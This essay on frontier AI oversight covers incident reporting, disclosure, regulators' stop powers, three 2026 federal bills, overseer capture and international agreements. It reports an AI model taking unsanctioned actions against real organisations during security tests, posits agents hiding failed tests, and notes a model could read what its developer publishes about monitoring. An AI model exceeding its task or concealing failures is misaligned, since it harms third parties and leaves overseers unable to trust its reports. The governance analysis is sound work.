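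SB 53 would probably not have made the company report any sooner. A false tip that harms nobody is unlikely to count as a critical safety incident, and the 15-day reporting deadline starts running only when a developer discovers such an incident. A company that monitors its agents poorly therefore gets more time to report. A better rule would also require developers to tell affected third parties promptly, however minor the incident, and to report how long each incident went unnoticed.

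On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, published a report on its own tests of Claude Mythos 5, in which the model had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that this happened in nine of 43 runs. In these tests, AISI had connected the model to the internet on purpose. Anthropic had told Congress, in a letter it later walked back, that the earlier break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". A configuration error can explain how a model reached the internet, but not why a model with permitted access went beyond its task. The public had grounds to question the company's explanation because an outside body had seen the behaviour and could publish it.

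### Secrecy and disclosure

Developers have good reasons to keep some things secret. Anthropic said it redacted METR's assessment to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In the race model, the leader takes fewer precautions when it can see that a rival is close. Details of how a company watches its staff would help a thief, so the April guide recommends sending them to regulators in a confidential annex. The guide also warns that a misbehaving model might read what its developer publishes about monitoring. But the same redactions also protect a company's profits and reputation, and outsiders can't tell why the company redacted a particular paragraph.

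The case for openness is stronger for AI risk than for a settled field such as accounting. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because there are no agreed methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. An accountant can keep a client's ledgers private because it is well known what accountants check. Reviewers of AI risk rely on judgement, and other researchers can't improve that judgement without seeing the evidence behind it.

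Developers could settle many cases by publishing safety findings and keeping capability results confidential. They can also publish incident descriptions and safety cases, and disclose research methods and security controls to a regulator whose staff can understand them. Evidence about how fast AI is speeding up research is harder to handle, because it is important to the public and valuable to rivals. A competitor would learn very little from the 1.97 figure but might learn a lot from the experiments behind it.

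The company should not make the final decision on where that line falls. A regulator or an agreed arbitrator could review each redaction and restore passages that the company removed only because they were embarrassing. Redactions should also expire. Research secrets lose value quickly in this industry, so Anthropic could release the evidence from METR's November assessment after 18 months. Other experts could then judge whether METR had interpreted it correctly.

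## Giving outsiders the power to stop a project

METR could tell the public that Anthropic's evidence was weak, but it had no power to delay a training run. Outsiders have that power only if the law, or a contract the company can't cancel, gives it to them. Most existing authority applies after a release or an accident. In late 2026, American legislators and the heads of two leading AI companies proposed powers that would apply earlier.

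### Forms of outside power

The table lists the powers roughly from weakest to strongest. An embedded evaluator is an outside examiner, usually from government, who works on a developer's premises.

| Power | What triggers it | Who decides | How a developer could comply in form only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required disclosure | A date or an event, such as a new model or an accident | The developer, which chooses what to write | Publish a long framework that commits it to little |
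| Fines and liability | A broken rule, or harm to somebody | A court, after a prosecutor or victim sues | Pay each time and change nothing |
| Approval before release | A planned launch | A regulator | Submit a mild version and keep the stronger one for internal use |
| Approval before training | A planned run above a set size | A regulator | Split one large run into several small ones |
| Embedded evaluators | Anything they notice | Usually the agency they report to | Give them desks and hold the important meetings elsewhere |
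| A licence that officials can withdraw | A serious or repeated breach | The licensing body, usually with an appeal to a court | Become so important to the economy or the army that no official dares to withdraw it |

Fines deter a company only if they are large compared with what it gains by breaking the rule. California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. A developer with yearly revenue of $500 million, the threshold for the heaviest duties, takes that in within 18 hours. Liability can cost far more, but a company worth $50 billion that causes $500 billion of damage can pay for only a tenth of it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on one blueprint for federal rules, describes liability for severe harm as the hardest part to define, because the blueprint contains a principle but no workable standard.

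Requiring a regulator's approval before training can prevent a dangerous model from being built. But the regulator has to judge the model from tests of smaller ones, and will sometimes block a safe model or approve a dangerous one.

Embedded evaluators could help because they would see the plans, the small trials and the arguments among staff. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the Pentagon already stations inspectors in its contractors' factories, and proposes examiners modelled on federal oversight of large banks and nuclear power plants. Senator Adam Schiff, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), called independent monitors inside AI companies "one of the most promising suggestions". The precedents are mixed, since examiners were working inside the largest American banks before the 2008 financial crisis. AI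 evaluators would also have few settled rules to apply, unlike bank examiners checking a balance sheet.

An evaluator also needs employees who are willing to talk. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026, and that one of them believed it was because they had put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Whether or not that is true, colleagues who believe it will be careful about what they tell an evaluator.

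### What the law allows in December 2026

Of the four places in the table, only the European Union and China have written rules that let officials take a general-purpose AI model or service off the market.

| Place | What officials can demand | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| California | Safety frameworks, summaries of risk assessments and incident reports. The attorney general can seek fines. | Nothing under SB 53 |
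| New York | Similar documents from 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Nothing under the RAISE Act |
| European Union | Documents and access to test a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. | The European Commission can make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| China | A security assessment and registration of the algorithm, for public services that can shape opinion or mobilise people | Regulators can order a provider to suspend a service |

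New York nearly went further. The RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in 2025, would have banned releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed the ban. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also lists Illinois among the states with laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. Most existing American law therefore falls in the first two rows of the earlier table.

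The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. These powers are strongest over models that a developer offers in Europe. The AI Act exempts research and development done before a model reaches the market, so the Commission would struggle to halt a training run in Texas.

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 2023, likewise exempt developers that do not offer their services to the Chinese public. However, the Chinese government can do more than its written rules suggest. In 2020, regulators halted the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. A government with that much informal power could probably stop an AI project too, but it could also take the project over, and no independent court would be likely to prevent that.

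No US statute lets the government stop a frontier model, but the government has influence. In October the White House set up the Super Intelligence (SI) Force, which later set the year-end deadline for hiring external auditors. Hashim and colleagues say the Trump administration's current approach is, in effect, to approve new models in advance. Informal approval can be quick and may have prevented some bad releases. But a company that wants to challenge a refusal has no clear decision to appeal, and the public cannot tell whether officials refused a model because it was dangerous or because its maker had annoyed them.

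### The three federal bills

Members of Congress proposed several ways to fill this gap in 2026. In July, after the hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents, House members introduced a "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would have let the government block models, imposed a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions), and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

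Whether federal law should override state law was the main dispute for much of the year. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the Great American AI Act, a forerunner of the FRONTIER Act, the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws. Consumer groups and AI safety organisations also asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed, along with standards set by government and mandatory independent audits, in a September letter to Senate leaders published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026).

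By December, none of the three leading bills would override stronger state laws. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service, a day after the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released its draft text. Congresswoman Lori Trahan had already revised the FRONTIER Act, which she first led with Republican Jay Obernolte. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in ways that matter to developers.

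| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Outside assessment, with no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Models must meet government standards before internal or external use |
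| Limits on how fast capabilities grow | No | No | Yes, if the regulator imposes them |
| Republican sponsors | None formally | None | One |

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already tests models for the Commerce Department, would run the SAFE system. It could limit the growth of a company's capabilities, or the computing power and other inputs that go into its models. It could also require a minimum level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues note that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The draft also makes developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Under this rule, Anthropic might have had to compensate the organisations that Claude broke into during security tests, without anyone having to prove a catastrophe.

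The SAFE Act's weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If the president signed the bill on 1 January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028. By comparison, OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in about two months.

Much depends on how a law defines acceptable risk. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Trahan has since revised, treats a model's risks as acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh them. A model with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage has an expected loss of $1 billion, so $2 billion in expected benefits would be enough for it to pass, even if the company's customers got all the benefits and strangers suffered all the damage. A limit on the chance of catastrophe, whatever the benefits,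 would protect those strangers better.

The same text covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It counts later fine-tuning towards the total, so a developer could not avoid the rule by calling part of the training an update. But the regulator could raise this threshold and not lower it. If a company found a way to build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, officials would have to ask Congress for a new law to cover it. Hibbard's threshold had the same weakness.

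The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the definition of catastrophic risk also changed between drafts. The forerunner of the FRONTIER Act left out the state laws' requirement that a catastrophe arise from a "single incident", but the July text restored it. A model that killed 60 people through 60 separate errors might therefore never count as a catastrophic risk.

### What the companies and their staff proposed

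Dario Amodei set out Anthropic's position in his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants legislation that requires risk assessments and outside testing, puts evaluators inside the laboratories, and lets the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause but proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

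The wait may be the most useful part, because it applies to internal use, when a faulty model could first damage its successors, and because it doesn't require anyone to prove danger. It is too short to resolve a deep scientific dispute but far longer than Anthropic's own 24-hour review.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a different proposal, which The Next Web described in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and each would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing a limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. But an agreement between companies would bind only those that joined, and an outsider could stop a member from cheating only if governments gave the agreement legal force.

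It would also need a measure of ability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric average of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next, so a lower figure means better prediction. If a model gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the average is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. Perplexity is easy to measure and doesn't depend on choosing a set of exam questions.

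Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that limiting it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful results. A company could hold its model's perplexity just above the limit while training it to carry out hacking tasks that last for days. Kaplan works for a competitor, but his objections are sound. A limit based on several private tests, which officials changed regularly, would be harder to game, but its results would be harder to compare over time.

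This measurement problem also affects the SAFE Act, because CAISI can't enforce a limit on growth that it can't measure. More than 1,100 AI company employees had asked for help with such problems on 28 July in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It called on the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter did not propose a regulator or specify who should decide, so it is compatible with all three bills. It is good evidence that many people building AI want somebody to be able to slow its development.

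Much of this resembles the looser version of the plan Hibbard wrote in 2003, with licensed projects and inspectors in the design teams. The SAFE Act comes closest to his use of inspectors. The MONITOR Act keeps his idea that a developer should have to justify its model to get approval. Under an emergency power, officials have to justify stopping the model instead, so it can go ahead when the evidence is unclear.

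### A disputed training run

Suppose a company plans a 90-day training run that costs $10 million a day and lets AI agents choose many of their own training tasks. In a small trial, an on-site evaluator finds that the agents hid failed tests in 6 of 200 tasks. The company blames a fault in its logs, repairs it, repeats the trial and finds one case in 200. If the repair made no difference, chance would put at least six of the seven cases in the first trial about 6% of the time, so reasonable people could disagree about whether it worked. Testing another 1,000 tasks would probably settle the question within days, but the company wants to start the run tomorrow.

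Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator would work for a private verification organisation that the company had hired and the government had licensed. The table shows the latest date for each step if that organisation decides on day 0 that its last favourable assessment no longer holds.

| Day | What happens | Money spent on the run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | If the verifier sees an imminent catastrophic risk, it must have told the Commerce Secretary by now. | $30 million |
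| 7 | The verifier sends a supplemental report to the company and the regulator. | $70 million |
| 14 | The company tells the verifier what it will do about the report. | $140 million |
| 21 | The verifier gives an opinion on whether that is adequate. | $210 million |
| 28 | The company sends its response and the opinion to the regulator. | $280 million |

None of the steps after day 3 stops the run. The company decides whether to continue, and after four weeks it has finished almost a third of the training and has a stronger financial reason to carry on. Under the act, it would face fines of up to $1 million a day for failings such as refusing access or missing a report. The rules cover only companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years, or about $9 million a day, so one daily fine would add at most 11% to a company's average daily spending on AI development.

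Only the Commerce Secretary can suspend the run, and must first find that it poses a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. Six hidden test failures in a trial are unlikely to meet that standard, so the company would probably be allowed to proceed. The Secretary could still issue a milder order, because the text allows restrictions on part of a project. For example, the order could let the run go ahead but require people to choose the agents' tasks.

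Under the SAFE draft, the evaluator would work for the government, and the result would depend on rules CAISI had already made. If CAISI required people to choose training tasks, the company would be in breach from the first day, regardless of who was right about the logs. Without such a rule, the evaluator would again need an emergency order from the Commerce Secretary. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes that power as meant for "a serious and immediate danger", which is no easier to prove. During the first 18 months, an emergency order would be the only way to stop the project.

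After that, the company would have another reason to listen to the evaluator, because its finished model would have to pass government tests before even its own staff could use it. A company that ignored the evaluator would risk spending $900 million on a model it couldn't use, so it would probably rather spend a few days on another 1,000 tasks.

Neither proposal works very well in the ordinary case, where the evidence is worrying but not alarming. A short hold would be better. The evaluator could delay the run for seven days while a second team repeated the disputed test. The run would then start unless the regulator extended the hold and gave its reasons in writing. The delay would cost at most $70 million if the chips stood idle, and less if the company used them for other work.

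### Who checks the overseers

Anyone who can stop a project has power over the people who run it, and Yudkowsky's warning about moral hazard in overseers applies to officials as much as to anyone else.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry gets control of the rules meant to restrain it. Big companies can do this by asking for expensive rules that small competitors can't afford. A high threshold avoids much of that problem. Under the FRONTIER text, verifiers would examine only developers that had both revenue above $5 billion over three years and the spending described above, so a start-up with 40 staff wouldn't have to pay for a verifier.

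Companies can also capture regulation by making it weak, and there is better evidence of this danger. In October, Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating its own draft bill. *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International, 2026) reports that a judge in Washington could halt a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that this might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said it would revise the draft after the criticism. Amodei's plan a few weeks later was much stronger. Sacks was right to be suspicious of rules that companies write for themselves,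 but the solution is to have someone else write the rules.

Capture can happen without bad intentions, because so few people know the subject. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), which has 13 authors, examines how California is implementing SB 53. One of the 13 is Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the trustee who took a job at Anthropic in August. He may have contributed before he took the job, and as a former judge of California's highest court he is well qualified to write about the state's laws, but a state still has to look hard to find independent advice.

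Private verifiers have a more direct conflict of interest, because the companies they examine pay them. In an announcement on Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of the organisation Fathom argued for a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes". But competition can reward leniency, as it did among the agencies that rated mortgage bonds before 2008. To discourage leniency, the July FRONTIER text lets the regulator revoke a verifier's licence if a model it approved proves unsafe. It also shields verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so the threat of losing the licence has to be the main deterrent. Letting the regulator assign verifiers to companies would do more to prevent leniency.

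Another weakness is that the government may lack expertise. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that a government approval rule would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release. It adds that government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new private industry, since there are only about five frontier laboratories. If each laboratory needed eight evaluators, the government would need only 40 people, but the laboratories would offer many of them several times their government salary. The government would have to pay evaluators more than it normally pays its staff, and bar them for a few years from joining any company they had examined.

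The most dangerous overseers are officials who want the AI for themselves. Jay Clayton, who leads the SI Force, is the Director of National Intelligence, and his agencies are obvious customers for the best hacking models. An official whose informal approval developers need could offer to clear a release quickly in return for a private version that doesn't refuse requests. The Pentagon has shown, in its dispute with Anthropic, that it will use its legal powers against a developer that won't drop its limits. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* analyses an earlier proposal that would have had the Energy Department evaluate advanced AI and left nationalisation open as a way to manage superintelligence.

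The July FRONTIER text offers little protection against this. It excludes the "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, and the Commerce Secretary, who answers to the president, appoints the head of the new regulator. State attorneys general provide a useful check because they can receive the verifiers' reports and sue, but their cases have to wait if the federal Attorney General sues over the same violations. An administration that wanted to protect a friendly company could file its own suit and pursue it slowly.

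Hibbard relied on public pressure, but the public can't examine a secret order. Courts can, if a judge with the necessary clearance reviews each order within days and both the company and the evaluator can appeal. Legislators from more than one party should receive every order and refusal in confidence, including refusals to act. A company should also be able to report an official who asks for private access, just as staff can report their managers.

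Dividing the authority among several overseers also helps, as long as one timid overseer can't block everything. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a federal agency, a state regulator and a court-appointed panel each judge training runs independently. Each recognises 90% of dangerous runs and wrongly objects to 5% of safe ones.

| Rule | Dangerous runs halted | Safe runs halted |
|---|---|---|
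| One overseer decides alone | 90% | 5% |
| Any of the three can halt a run | 99.9% | 14.3% |
| Two of the three must agree | 97.2% | 0.7% |
| All three must agree | 72.9% | 0.01% |

The second and third rules work well together if any overseer can impose a seven-day hold but two must agree to extend it. An official who wanted to extort a company could then delay a run for only a week. Real overseers would make some of the same mistakes, especially if they relied on the same tests, so the gains would be smaller. Yudkowsky's rule of two consents would still apply to dangerous uses of a finished model, because officials should not be able to order such a use by themselves, however many of them agree.

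### Developers beyond one country's reach

All of this assumes that the developer is within the overseer's jurisdiction. Three initiatives in November 2026 tried to extend oversight further, but none would let an outsider stop a project.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November by six countries and ten companies, is the most concrete agreement. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that signatories promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not.

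On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. A week later, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*. Britain will seek agreement on human oversight, incident disclosure and independent checks when it leads the G20 in 2027. Both plans could eventually include the United States and China. Including them matters more than strict wording, because a developer in a country that stays out can ignore the rules.

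Shared alerts may be the most useful addition for now. If a French official learns that an American model has deceived its testers, the European Commission can investigate and order the developer to withdraw it from the European market, even if the US government does nothing. The developer could still use the model in the United States but would lose some of the revenue that pays for the next one.
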